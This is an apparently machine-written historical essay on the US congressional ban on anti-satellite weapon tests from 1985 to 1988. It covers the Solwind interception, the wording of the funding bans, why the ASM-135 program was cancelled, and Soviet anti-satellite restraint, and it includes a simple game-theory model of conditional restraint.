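# The US congressional ban on anti-satellite weapon tests, 1985–88, as a case of unilateral restraint

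## What was tested in 1985, and what did Congress then forbid?

On 13 September 1985 the US Air Force destroyed Solwind, an American research satellite in low orbit, with an anti-satellite weapon (ASAT), a missile launched from an F-15 fighter. Three months later Congress barred further tests of the missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing its own ASAT. The ban was still in force when the Reagan administration cancelled the missile in 1988. The episode is a case of unilateral restraint because the United States held back from testing without a negotiated agreement. Its outcome is known, so it offers some evidence on whether holding back first is worthwhile, a question that has come up again over artificial intelligence.

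### Two weapons

By the early 1980s both superpowers relied on satellites for much of their military activity, which made satellites targets. *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World* (Hunter 1995), a thesis by an Air Force space officer, cites an admiral's 1984 estimate that satellites relayed 85 percent of the US Navy's communications. The earlier American anti-satellite weapon was a nuclear warhead on a Thor rocket, which the Air Force kept in limited deployment until 1975. Using it would also have harmed the United States, because in the weeks after a detonation the added radiation in low orbit would damage many more satellites than the one under attack (Union of Concerned Scientists 2019). Using such a weapon, though not possessing it, would also have violated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

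The Soviet Union had a co-orbital weapon, which enters orbit and approaches its target there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Space Heats Up*, the first test came in 1968, and a former US defense secretary described the weapon as operational in early 1978. It threatened satellites at low altitude. In a 1987 paper on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Reagan administration stressed that many critical American systems flew there. Members of Congress disagreed about how well the weapon worked. In a debate covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House*, Ken Kramer, a Colorado Republican, counted at least nine successful Soviet tests, while Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, replied that the weapon had failed every test of its heat-seeking ability. Both could be right if the successful tests used another kind of guidance.

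President Jimmy Carter ordered an American counterpart in 1978, under what Hunter calls a two-track policy of developing the weapon without deploying it while seeking arms control. The resulting ASM-135 was a direct-ascent missile, one that climbs straight to its target without entering orbit. It was about 5.5 meters long, weighed 1,180 kilograms and was carried beneath an F-15. Its two solid-fuel rocket stages lifted the miniature homing vehicle, a 14-kilogram cylinder about the shape of a tin can, which had no explosive warhead and destroyed its target by colliding with it.

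Before release, the second stage spun the small homing vehicle up to about 30 revolutions per second. An infrared sensor, cooled with liquid helium, turned with it, and the timing with which a warm object crossed the strips of the detector gave the object's direction. The vehicle did not have to measure range or altitude, and it measured neither, because when two bodies are on a collision course, the direction from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks. The guidance system only had to detect any drift in the line of sight and cancel it by firing some of the 64 small rocket motors around the vehicle's circumference. Eight of those motors carried half charges for fine corrections just before impact.

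### The shot at Solwind

As late as June 1985, the Air Force expected to shoot at a balloon carrying an infrared transmitter. The Defense Department wanted to finish a test before Congress could forbid one, so it chose a real satellite instead, and this was the only test that left a cloud of debris. NASA learned of the plan in July and predicted from a model that fragments would still be in orbit in the 1990s, which would force it to add shielding to its planned space station.

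Major Wilbert "Doug" Pearson flew the F-15 to a point about 320 kilometers west of Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He pulled up at Mach 1.22 and 3.8 g into a 65-degree climb. The missile launched automatically at 11,600 meters, after the aircraft had slowed to Mach 0.93. Its two stages burned in turn, and the second pointed and spun the homing vehicle. The vehicle then separated and steered itself into the Solwind satellite at an altitude of roughly 525 kilometers, hitting it at 6.7 kilometers per second.

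The arithmetic shows why no explosive was necessary. The kinetic energy of the homing vehicle, relative to the satellite, was

½ × 14 kg × (6,700 m/s)² ≈ 3.14 × 10⁸ joules,

or about 314 megajoules. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules, so the impact was worth roughly 75 kilograms of TNT, more than five times the vehicle's own weight in explosive. Solwind, at around 900 kilograms, was also some 65 times heavier than the thing that hit it. In a collision that lopsided very little energy goes into shoving the wreck along, and more than 98 percent of it is left to break, heat and scatter the two bodies.

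Trackers counted 285 fragments. The pieces were so dark that NASA's telescopes could barely find them, though the agency had expected torn, bright metal. Its scientists suspected a coating of soot, formed when the heat vaporized plastics inside the satellite and the vapor condensed on the metal. Eight trackable pieces remained in orbit by January 1998, and the last came down on 9 May 2004, nearly nineteen years after the test. The space station escaped the trouble NASA had feared, partly by luck. A very strong peak of solar activity from 1989 to 1991 swelled the upper atmosphere, which dragged the debris down early, and the station itself fell years behind schedule.

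Some scientists were furious about the choice of target. Solwind carried a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks out the Sun's disk to photograph its outer atmosphere, and one solar physicist called the satellite "the backbone of coronal research" over the previous seven years. Two of its instruments still worked on the day the test destroyed it. But the Air Force had a case for choosing it. Five instruments had failed, the batteries were failing, and the last tape recorder had broken that spring, so the satellite could send data only while in contact with a ground station, usually for about fifteen minutes at a time. Its operators were already discussing an end to the mission, and extended it by some weeks only to keep the target operating. The test ended a limited and expensive supply of data that no other source provided in quite the same form.

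### Conditions before the ban

Congress had been setting terms for such a test since 1983 through funding bans, which are clauses in spending laws that forbid the use of public money for a stated purpose. At first the House did not support a strong ban. In July 1983 it voted 275 to 142 against a proposal by John Seiberling, an Ohio Democrat, to stop all flight tests of anti-satellite weapons until Congress authorized them (*98th Congress > House > Vote 250*, 1983, in the Voteview roll-call database).

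The U.S. Congress passed a milder measure that September. It forbade spending on tests of "any explosive or inert antisatellite warheads" against objects in space unless the President certified both that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a mutual and verifiable ban with the Soviet Union and that testing was necessary in the meantime to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security.

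The Soviet Union announced a freeze on its own tests in 1983. In May 1984 the House went further than before and voted 238 to 181 to forbid American tests against objects in space while that freeze lasted, as NZPA-AP reported in *House votes to cut off cash for combat role*. The House had to compromise with the Senate that October. The conference text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Making Continuing Appropriations for the Fiscal Year 1985, and for Other Purposes* (1984), paused the tests until 1 March 1985 at the earliest. It then allowed up to three tests against objects in space before the fiscal year ended in September, provided that the President sent Congress a certificate and waited 15 days.

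The certificate now had four parts. The two new ones stated that testing would not be an irreversible step gravely damaging the prospects for negotiation, and that it was consistent with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The part about diplomacy was weaker. It replaced the 1983 law's reference to negotiating a ban with a reference to the strictest limits "consistent with the national security interests of the United States", which left much to the judgment of whoever signed it. The scope had also narrowed from any American anti-satellite warhead to the F-15's homing vehicle alone. Congress wrote the same certificate into a second law that month, but with a different limit on tests. *Public Law 98-525* (1984) allowed no more than two *successful* tests, so a miss would have counted against the first law's limit but not this one. The difference had no effect because the Air Force fired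 at a satellite only once that year.

President Reagan signed the certificate on 20 August 1985. The statement (Reagan Library, 1985) affirms all four points, but also calls a comprehensive ban unverifiable and against the national interest. Under the 1984 wording, these positions did not formally contradict each other. But the certificate could do little to restrain a president who wanted to test, because every condition depended on the administration's opinion of its own conduct. The 15 days ended in early September, and Pearson took off the following week.

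### The supporters and their reasons

The campaign for a stricter measure had continued through that spring and summer. In the Senate, John Kerry of Massachusetts proposed a moratorium on tests against objects in space, which failed by 35 to 50 on 24 May, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 95* (1985). In the House, an amendment by George E. Brown Jr., a California Democrat who would sponsor the measure every year until 1988, passed by 229 to 193 on 26 June. It forbade such tests unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

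The argument that best fits the amendment was about rivalry. Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington State, warned that the Soviets would match whatever the United States built. AuCoin noted that they had not tested while the Americans were holding off, and called this "tacit arms control". Supporters also had a low opinion of the Soviet weapon, which AuCoin described as "as nearly useless as a weapon can be". Two years later, the Los Angeles Times article *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reported Brown's argument that the weapon was still worth restraining because more testing would let the Soviets improve it. A mutual halt would leave the Soviets with a crude weapon and the Americans with an unfinished one, a tradeoff Brown accepted.

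Opponents of the weapon, in Hunter's summary, held that the United States depended on its military satellites more than the Soviet Union did, and so would lose more if the two sides attacked each other's satellites. They also feared that if each side could disable the other's warning and communications satellites, each would have a reason in a crisis to strike before it lost its own.

Dicks and Brown also pointed out that the estimated cost of the program had risen from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion in 1985. This may have won votes, but it was a poor argument for the amendment. Brown's text would have let testing start again as soon as Moscow broke its freeze, and a Soviet test would not have made the missile less expensive. A member moved by cost alone should have wanted to cancel the program.

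### The ban of December 1985

Republicans predicted in June that the Senate's version, which let the President test after certifying an effort to negotiate, would win again, and at first it did. *Public Law 99-145* (1985), enacted on 8 November, eight weeks after the Solwind test, kept the four-part certificate and allowed up to three more tests before 1 October 1986.

Six weeks later the House side got its ban through a different bill. Section 8097 of *Public Law 99-190* (1985), the catchall spending law of 19 December, was a single sentence. It denied money from that law "or any other Act" for any effort "to carry out a test of the Space Defense System (anti-satellite weapon)", which here meant the F-15 missile program, "against an object in space". The ban would lift only once "the President certifies to Congress" that the Soviets had tested "a dedicated anti-satellite weapon" against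 such an object "after October 3, 1985".

The ban was therefore conditional restraint, which would lapse if the Soviet Union did what the United States had forgone. Contemporary reports sometimes omitted this condition. The Los Angeles Times, in *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, wrote that Congress had "flatly banned" tests against objects in space through 30 September 1986, the end of the fiscal year. The condition set this law apart from its predecessors. Under the earlier certificates the President could clear a test by vouching for American diplomacy, but under section 8097 Reagan could clear one only by reporting a fairly specific kind of Soviet act. Because the law said "dedicated", on a plain reading a Soviet test of a long-range missile, a missile defense or a test laser would not have released the United States, although all of these had some inherent ability to harm satellites,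 as advocates of the American weapon liked to point out.

The wording probably also explains why some accounts have the ban taking effect in October 1985 and others in December. October cannot be right, because Congress was still permitting tests in the November law. The mistake most likely comes from the clause's cutoff date of 3 October, which marks when Soviet behavior began to count rather than when the American ban began. The fiscal year to which the law applied started on 1 October, which may also have added to the confusion.

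### What stayed legal

Section 8097 was a test moratorium, a halt to testing that can be lifted and need not limit research, production or possession. The Air Force could keep building the missile, modifying F-15s to carry it and flying it, as long as it did not aim the missile at a target in orbit. Supporters had intended this. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* noted in its summary of Brown's June amendment that general research and less advanced testing could continue, and the bill that carried the amendment also provided $101 million to develop the weapon.

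The Air Force put two purpose-built target satellites into orbit a day before Congress settled on the ban. They stayed there unused. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own* reported that congressional restrictions had kept the test from being completed.

The Air Force continued testing by aiming the missile at stars. A star gives off infrared radiation that the homing vehicle's sensor can lock on to, but it is far out of reach, so these flights were not tests against an object in space in the sense the clause was meant to cover. The Air Force had tried this before the ban, in November 1984, but the missile failed. In January 1986, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the Air Force wanted two or three more such flights by the end of September to keep "at least some momentum for the program". It flew two, on 22 August and 29 September 1986, and both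 succeeded.

These flights were useful tests of the launch, both rocket stages and the homing vehicle's ability to find and follow a source of heat. They also addressed a worry that warming on the way up through the atmosphere might upset the sensor. They did not test the hard part, the final corrections before a collision, because a star does not approach the missile at several kilometers per second and its direction barely changes. Peace Magazine (1986) argued that star tests were too unlike an attack on a satellite to give the Air Force confidence in its weapon. The magazine favored the ban and so had an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. The ASM-135 flew five times in all, and only one flight, the shot at a satellite, provided evidence that the whole system worked.

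### Renewals

Section 8097 set no end date, but Congress treated the ban as needing renewal with each year's defense budget, and Brown kept proposing it. The House backed it by 222 to 197 in August 1986, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 748* (1986), and by 229 to 188 in May 1987, largely along party lines. In December 1987, Congress gave the measure the heading "one-year United States moratorium on testing antisatellite weapons" in *Public Law 100-180* (1987).

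On 28 April 1988 Brown asked the House to extend the ban indefinitely, still on condition that the Soviets did not test. The House had passed the one-year version three times in a row, but it rejected this one by 205 to 197. The Los Angeles Times reported in *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* that the administration had already dropped its plans to test and that its budget request for the coming year included no money for tests against objects in space.

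## Why was the program cancelled in 1988?

The ban was probably the main reason the program ended when it did, but rising costs and the missile's limits had already made it easy to give up. The Air Force proposed the cancellation in December 1987, publicly citing Congress's extension of the test ban for another year and the need to cut the defense budget.

### The decision

The timing of the cancellation is consistent with both reasons. On 20 November 1987 the White House and Congress reached a deficit-reduction agreement that took $33 billion out of the Pentagon's plan for fiscal 1989, which began in October 1988. Frank Carlucci became Secretary of Defense four days later, and the law renewing the ban followed on 4 December. Carlucci announced the cancellation in February 1988, and the program formally ended in March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reduced Defense Budget Entails Risk,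 Carlucci Says*, he would willingly have cut other programs to pay for tests, but "absent the authority to test" he no longer thought the missile worth scarce money.

The budget deal only partly explains the cancellation. For fiscal 1987 the Air Force had asked for $324.1 million for the anti-satellite missile, about 0.1 percent of the $299.5 billion that Carlucci was now requesting for defense. The budget that dropped the missile also sought an extra $1 billion for "Star Wars", the planned defense against nuclear missiles. Midgetman, a small nuclear missile, lost $2 billion but kept $200 million so that the next administration could revive it. Carlucci left no such option for the anti-satellite missile. The deal forced him to choose among programs, and he said he had sacrificed some that were elaborate or politically contentious, as the anti-satellite missile was on both counts.

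The administration had asked for no test money, and in September 1988 section 216 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-456* (1988) barred the Air Force from spending the $16 million left "following cancellation of that program by the Secretary of Defense". The section names the F-15 missile, so it cannot refer to another weapon. Ranger (1988) wrongly said that the program had survived. In *Red Horizons*, a lecture given on 3 May 1988 at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Ranger said that limits on testing had almost ended the program early that year, but that the administration's arguments had saved it. Ranger may have mistaken the administration's continuing interest in anti-satellite weapons for a reprieve.

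### Cost

An often repeated account is that the program's estimated cost rose from $500 million to $5.3 billion by 1986. Both figures appear without a source in Zeus News' *Anti-Satellite Weapons*, a copy of an overview by the defense website GlobalSecurity.org. The estimates in between are better documented. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported estimates of $3.6 billion in *U.S. Antisatellite Program Needs a Fresh Look* (1983) and $4.1 billion in *Status Of The U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985).

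| Date of estimate | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $500 million | Zeus News |
| 1982 | $1.5 billion | Dicks and Brown, in the House |
| January 1983 | $3.6 billion | GAO |
| December 1984 | $4.1 billion | GAO |
| 1986 | $5.3 billion | Zeus News |

Some of this growth may not be real, because the 1982 figure may have left out the cost of buying the missiles. The $4.1 billion included $2.64 billion for buying them and $1.40 billion for development, and the 1982 figure is very close to the development cost alone.

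Taken at face value, though, the estimate rose by $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion of it before the ban. The ban can therefore account for at most a quarter of the rise, and probably less. In June 1985, GAO already expected a further increase because the contractor's production estimates were higher than the Air Force had planned.

Earlier decisions by Congress also contributed to the cancellation. Congress withheld fiscal 1984 money for advance purchases until the President reported on arms control. Air Force officials told GAO that this delayed contracts for slow-to-make parts from January to June 1984, which pushed back the date the weapon could enter service.

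### Technical trouble

The overview copied by Zeus News also lists problems with the homing guidance as a cause. Air Force reviewers had serious doubts about the whole system before the shot at Solwind. In May 1985 an independent review group listed 30 technical concerns to resolve before the flight. Sixteen involved the weapon, including the only two rated high risk, and the other 14 involved the purpose-built target. The group put the chance of meeting every major objective below 50 percent, and officials said they could do nothing reasonable to improve it.

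The shot succeeded. Firing at Solwind had spared the Air Force the 14 problems with the target, but the hit was still good evidence that the homing vehicle could work. It was poor evidence of how often it would work. Suppose that every shot has the same, independent chance *p* of hitting. The chance of *n* hits in *n* shots is then *pⁿ*, and the lowest value of *p* that a standard 95 percent test would not rule out is

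*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

With one hit in one shot, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the weapon's hit rate is 5 percent. Three more hits without a miss, in the three tests the Pentagon later planned for 1988, would have raised it to about 47 percent, which is still low for a weapon. More flights aimed at stars could not have raised the bound, because they could not produce hits.

Later accounts disagree about how much technical problems contributed to the cancellation. An Air Force history, *Antisatellite Systems*, describes the missile as highly successful technologically and blames budget limits and Congress for its end. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* blames cost overruns and "technical glitches" as well as the politics of arms control. The flight record fits the Air Force history better. The Air Force itself considered the second flight, in November 1984, only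 a partial success, but the next three succeeded, the last more than a year before the Air Force proposed cancelling the program. However, difficulty in combining several new technologies had delayed the missile's planned entry into service from 1985 to 1987.

The missile could also reach only satellites in low orbits, a limit that more testing could not remove. In March 1987 the Air Force wanted to double its reach, either by giving it a stronger first stage or by launching the homing vehicle from the ground on a rocket such as the Army's Pershing 2. Brigadier General Robert Rankine, who directed space systems in the Air Force's development office, said this would only match the altitude the Soviets had already demonstrated.

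### Support within the Air Force

The Air Force did not fight hard for the missile. In 1984 its under secretary, Edward Aldridge, told a House committee that the service had "some concerns" about the conditions on testing but could accept them. In May 1985, seven months before the ban, the under secretary's office ordered a reassessment of the program, including whether the missile still met the military's requirements. Aldridge did not mention the missile in a long interview about space in July 1986.

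The missile's purpose may explain some of this. Its most important targets were Soviet satellites that could find American warships, so the Navy had the most to gain from it. But in the early 1980s admirals told Congress that the fleet could jam those satellites, or avoid them by spreading out and keeping its radios and radars quiet. Hunter suggests that the Navy was unenthusiastic because the program belonged to the Air Force. The Air Force was thus paying for a weapon that the Navy, its main beneficiary, did not much want. The Navy came to support the missile in the mid-1980s, as Soviet satellites improved.

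Some senior officers argued for anti-satellite weapons in 1987, which counts against the idea that the military was simply indifferent. General John Piotrowski, who took over US Space Command that February, campaigned for them throughout the year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Risk in Space* reports that the head of Air Force Systems Command and the service's chief of plans both strongly backed fielding them. But the campaign started more than a year after the ban, and an officer could support anti-satellite weapons without supporting this particular program.

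Support for the program was already lukewarm before the ban, so the ban did not cause that. The weak support probably explains why the Air Force offered to cut this program when it needed savings.

### How the causes fed one another

Halting tests raised the program's costs. Its contracts cost about $10 million a month in fiscal 1986, according to GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986), so a year's delay could add about $120 million before any new work. The two target satellites, which had cost $20 million and had a limited working life, were also aging in orbit.

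The halt also made production hard to justify. The Air Force planned to buy as many as 112 missiles, according to Parsch (2002), in *Vought ASM-135 ASAT*, but it built only 15. All 15 were for development, and production never began. By May 1986 the Air Force had bought all of them and had no contract for production missiles. An Air Force official told GAO that money for the program would not be well spent without shots at targets, and the auditors agreed that such tests were critical. The missile had made only one interception, which gave Congress a good reason to refuse production money. Hunter records that Congress funded the program in full through fiscal 1985, cut procurement sharply in 1986, and denied it altogether in 1987 and 1988.

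Buying fewer missiles would have made each one more expensive. The Air Force cut the program by two-thirds in 1987 to limit costs, Zeus News reports. If the cut applied evenly to the 112 planned missiles, about 37 would have remained. The $1.40 billion for development would then have come to about $38 million per missile instead of $12.5 million, excluding production costs. An Air Force paper of October 1986 had already noted that support had eroded because of high costs and limited capability.

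This makes it hard to say how much each cause contributed, and the people who tried had something to gain. In March 1986 two leading House Democrats, Les Aspin and George Brown, publicly opposed continuing the program. The White House replied in a statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), that many of the program's problems were due to the test ban and "other congressional program adjustments". It also admitted that the President was concerned about costs and technical problems. The ban was then fourteen weeks old, too recent to have caused much of the trouble, so the White House's claim depends mostly on the earlier restrictions and cuts.

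Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that numerous development problems had contributed to the cancellation along with opposition in Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in April 1988. Coughlin knew the program well, since GAO had given him a classified briefing on it two years earlier. But he had also argued against competing with the Soviets in anti-satellite weapons, so it suited him to attribute the cancellation partly to the missile's own faults. Blaming Congress likewise suited the White House.

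### The 1987 plan

The administration's actions in 1987 are better evidence than either side's statements. Reagan had asked for a full review of the program in the fall of 1986. According to the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), the review found that the F-15 missile was the only realistic way to counter Soviet satellites soon. In 1988, the Pentagon planned to conduct three tests against targets in space, restart preparations for production, and request advance production money. The Los Angeles Times' *New Space Satellite-Killer Tests Planned* reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the tests would allow the weapon to enter service very early in the 1990s.

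By then the administration knew about the cost, the technical history and the altitude limit, and it still asked for the money. Nine months later the Air Force proposed cancelling the program. The missile had not flown in between, so no test had failed. But Congress had renewed the ban and again refused production money, the deficit deal had cut the budget, and Carlucci had replaced Weinberger, who had been much fonder of expensive new weapons. The change of secretary makes the two decisions harder to compare, but Rankine had already given Carlucci's reason in March 1987, when he told reporters that it was "not meaningful" to go on without tests against targets in space.

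### What would have happened without the ban?

The program would probably have survived the budget of February 1988 if Congress had allowed testing. The Air Force had missiles, targets and a test plan, and Rankine and Carlucci both said the obstacle was the lack of permission to test. A 1990 Pentagon report to Congress attributed the cancellation to the funding cuts, the test bans, and the missile's limited potential against higher satellites. The Pentagon was by then asking Congress to support a new anti-satellite weapon, so it had a motive to stress the harm Congress had done. But its account matches what officials were saying before the decision.

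It is much less certain that the missile would have entered service. The House majority that banned the tests also opposed production, and could have refused to fund it even without a ban. The missile might plausibly have passed its tests and then gone into storage. An Air Force official told GAO in 1986 that the end of development, planned for 1988, would be the first sensible point to shelve the program with its technology proven.

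The House votes of 28 April 1988 are mixed evidence of whether the House would have kept blocking the missile's tests. Members rejected Brown's indefinite ban by 205 to 197, so if the Pentagon had kept the missile for one more year, the ban might have lapsed in time for the tests. But the missile had already been cancelled, and some members who had supported one-year bans may have seen no need for an indefinite one. The House also rejected, by 212 to 195, an amendment by William Dickinson, an Alabama Republican, to spend $100 million on a ground-based anti-satellite weapon. The Air Force had not requested that money, so the vote is only weak evidence of how the House would have treated a weapon the Pentagon wanted.

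When the ban lapsed, the Pentagon chose to develop a ground-launched weapon under the Army's lead instead of reviving the F-15 missile. That suggests the missile's limits mattered, although GAO had warned that restarting the program would be very costly, and that alone may explain the decision. Even without the ban, a full force of 112 missiles therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller force had perhaps about an even chance of entering service in the early 1990s.

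## Did the Soviet Union hold back too, and did restraint last?

The Soviet Union also held back from testing, with no known interception test after June 1982. After the Solwind shot, no country destroyed a satellite with a missile until 2007. But Soviet engineers kept developing anti-satellite weapons, and no known evidence links Moscow's choices to the American ban.

### Andropov's pledge

On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told nine visiting American senators that his country would not be "the first to put into outer space any type of anti-satellite weapon". Issraelyan (1983) circulated the official account to the Committee on Disarmament in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983*. Andropov called the decision a unilateral moratorium on launches, to last as long as other countries, including the United States, did not station such weapons in space.

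He spoke of launching and stationing weapons, and did not mention tests. The difference hardly mattered for the Soviet weapon, because any realistic test put it in orbit. The American ASM-135 never entered orbit, so the pledge, read literally, would still bind Moscow if the United States shot at a satellite with it. The Soviet Union did not resume its tests after the Solwind shot.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs Soviet decisions from the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. It traces the pledge to earlier Soviet efforts to ban space weapons and to a campaign by scientists. The pledge was not a direct response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the "Star Wars" program that Reagan had proposed that March.

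The Soviet Union gave up little at first by making the pledge. RussianSpaceWeb's *IS anti-satellite system* dates the last interception test to 18 June 1982, when Kosmos-1379 passed within lethal range of a target satellite, Kosmos-1375, three hours after launch. The program had been idle for fourteen months when Andropov made the pledge, and it had paused for longer before, from December 1971 to February 1976 and from May 1978 to April 1980. The pause that began in 1982 became the longest only in the late summer of 1986.

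After Congress passed its ban in December 1985, the two policies looked like a mutual freeze, since neither side was shooting at satellites and each had made its restraint conditional on the other's conduct. AuCoin's phrase "tacit arms control" fit the situation better than it had in June, when American law still allowed tests. But the conditions differed. The United States would be released if the Soviet Union tested a weapon against a satellite, while the Soviet Union would be released only if weapons were stationed in space.

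### How conditional restraint can hold

A repeated game, a standard model in game theory, shows why such an arrangement can last without a treaty. In each round, both sides choose whether to test. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both test. If only one side tests, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. In a single round, testing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both test and get 1 point each.

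Repetition can change this. Let each side hold back until the other tests, and then test in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a side gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*),

while cheating now is worth

4 + *w* + *w*² + … = 4 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/3. The cheater gains 1 today and loses 2 in every round after that. A government that expects the other side to notice its test would therefore have to care very little about the future to cheat.

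The model treats the two sides as identical, which they were not. The Soviets already had a tested weapon. The White House argued in 1987 that their moratorium was "possible only because they have a proven and deployed ASAT". Changing the payoffs shows how much this matters. If cheating pays *C*, mutual restraint *R* and mutual testing *T*, the required weight is

*w* ≥ (*C* − *R*) / (*C* − *T*).

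A further test would have taught the Soviets relatively little. If cheating was therefore worth only 3.2 to them, their threshold drops to 0.2/2.2, or about 9 percent. For the Americans, mutual restraint meant facing a finished weapon with an unfinished one. If that was worth 2 instead of 3, their threshold doubles to two thirds. If it was worth 1 or less, as Reagan in effect believed, no weight below 1 is enough, and the United States should test.

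These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how the House majority and the White House could agree on how restraint works and still disagree on what a freeze was worth to the side that was behind. The Soviet lead was also shrinking. According to Podvig, the interceptor's technology was outdated by the end of the decade, and the moratorium made it harder to modernize. The White House had claimed in 1987 that the pause had not eroded Soviet proficiency, which may have been true of the crews but was less true of the hardware.

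### Reagan's case and the replies

The Soviet monopoly was real, but its reach was limited. Fetter (1988), in *Protecting Our Military Space Systems*, noted that American missile-warning satellites and nearly all military communications satellites flew in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, too high for the Soviet weapon. Photoreconnaissance, weather and some navigation satellites flew low and were exposed. The White House also counted nuclear-armed missile interceptors around Moscow and two lasers at Sary-Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, as potential threats to satellites. It was fair to count them, but the F-15 missile could not have removed either threat.

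The American weapon would have been more threatening than the Soviet one in one respect, because it could hit satellites that warned Moscow of a nuclear attack. Many Soviet warning and communications satellites used elongated orbits that dipped to about 500 kilometers. Fetter noted that an F-15 operating from the Southern Hemisphere could attack them at the low point, though it would take up to 12 hours for all of them to pass through it. The White House wrote that the program was aimed at the low-orbiting satellites that threatened American forces, but Soviet planners could not have relied on that, given what else the missile could hit.

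The White House argued that only an anti-satellite weapon would deter attacks on American satellites. If the Soviets destroyed one, a president without such a weapon could either do little, which might invite more attacks, or strike something else, which Moscow might see as escalation. Fetter replied that a threat to retaliate in kind fails if the attacker gains more from destroying the other side's satellites than it loses when its own are destroyed. Because the United States depended more on satellites, Moscow might accept that exchange in a conventional war. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, had held the same view in the 1970s (Bateman 2021, *Restraint, Not Superiority, in Space*).

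This is a good reply, but it does not make the Soviet weapon less of a threat. If the United States had more to lose, it needed some other protection. Fetter recommended shielding satellites and negotiating limits, and estimated that making a satellite ten times more resistant to some lasers might add about 10 percent to its cost. But no reasonable amount of shielding would stop a direct hit. Fetter also conceded that weapons based on Earth, such as the F-15 missile, would not give either side as strong a reason to strike first as weapons in orbit would, because the enemy could not easily destroy them beforehand.

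Reagan had a stronger argument about targeting satellites. A test ban protected the Soviet satellites that tracked American warships. According to Bateman, Ford had approved an anti-satellite program to destroy such satellites, not to counter the Soviet weapon. Fetter accepted that each side would want to deny the other such help in a war, and suggested that both might keep low-altitude weapons and ban tests only at higher altitudes. Jamming or evading the satellites, the admirals' earlier answer, offered only partial protection, so supporters of the ban were accepting a military disadvantage.

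On verification, the White House argued that a few hidden weapons could do grave damage because the United States had so few satellites, and that many systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Fetter agreed with much of this. The existing weapons were small and easy to hide, and a missile fired at an empty point in space might not look like an anti-satellite test. These objections are strong against a ban on possession but weaker against the ban Congress passed, which covered only tests against objects in space. Western radars had followed Soviet interceptors for years, though with gaps. In July 1976 analysts suspected that Kosmos-843 had maneuvered deep over Soviet territory, where they could not see it.

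### What the Soviet Union kept building

Soviet development continued under the moratorium, and at least one program began because of American testing. The Soviet government approved Kontakt, a missile for the MiG-31 fighter, on 27 November 1984, two weeks after the second flight of the American ASM-135. Podvig calls Kontakt a direct response to the ASM-135. Kontakt was meant to reach satellites at altitudes of up to 600 kilometers. Flight tests were expected in 1989, but the missile never flew.

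Naryad-V was more ambitious. The government approved it in July 1985 in a large package of missile-defense and space programs. It would have used silo-based missiles to carry interceptors to targets at altitudes from low orbit to geostationary. Planners at one point discussed as many as one hundred interceptors.

Some accounts say that Mikhail Gorbachev refused to approve Naryad launches in 1987. This comes from the memoirs of Major General Anatoly Zavalishin, who was responsible for research and development projects at the Baikonur launch site. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Russian anti-satellite systems*, Zavalishin showed Gorbachev the old interceptor and a Naryad prototype that May, urged him to resume anti-satellite tests in orbit, and offered to disguise the launches. Gorbachev gave what Zavalishin called a "polite, but resolute refusal". The refusal therefore covered all anti-satellite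 tests in orbit, not just Naryad launches. Zavalishin, who wanted the tests, is the only witness to it.

Another Soviet decision makes the story plausible. In February 1987 officials cancelled the weapon-related experiments planned for Skif-DM, a prototype of an orbiting laser station. Podvig thinks they probably did so because the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 had made the Soviet leadership pay more attention to how its space programs affected the negotiations. Skif-DM flew on 15 May 1987 without those experiments and failed to reach orbit.

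Naryad flew a suborbital test on 20 November 1990. Podvig counts it as a test of the interceptor, but Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) classes it as a test of the rocket and upper stage. The foundation classes a second suborbital flight, on 20 December 1991, the same way. RussianSpaceWeb puts a question mark beside that flight, and Podvig found no sign of further anti-satellite tests after 1990. Neither flight had a target or entered orbit, so neither would have released the United States from the ban under the 1985 clause, even if the clause had still been in force.

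The upgraded co-orbital interceptor, IS-MU, entered service in April 1991. The moratorium had made the upgrade harder but did not prevent deployment. The foundation's list shows no test flight by this family of interceptors after 1982, so the new version apparently entered service without ever intercepting anything. The Soviet Foreign Ministry had tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end the project and strengthen its negotiating position. The defense industry resisted, arguing that the country would need the weapon against American missile-defense satellites or as a bargaining chip. Russia retired the interceptor in August 1993.

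### Did the American ban influence Moscow?

Podvig connects Soviet decisions to American missile tests, SDI and summit diplomacy, but not to the congressional ban. The ban also could not have started Soviet restraint, because Andropov made his pledge 28 months earlier, and it remained in place after the shot at Solwind.

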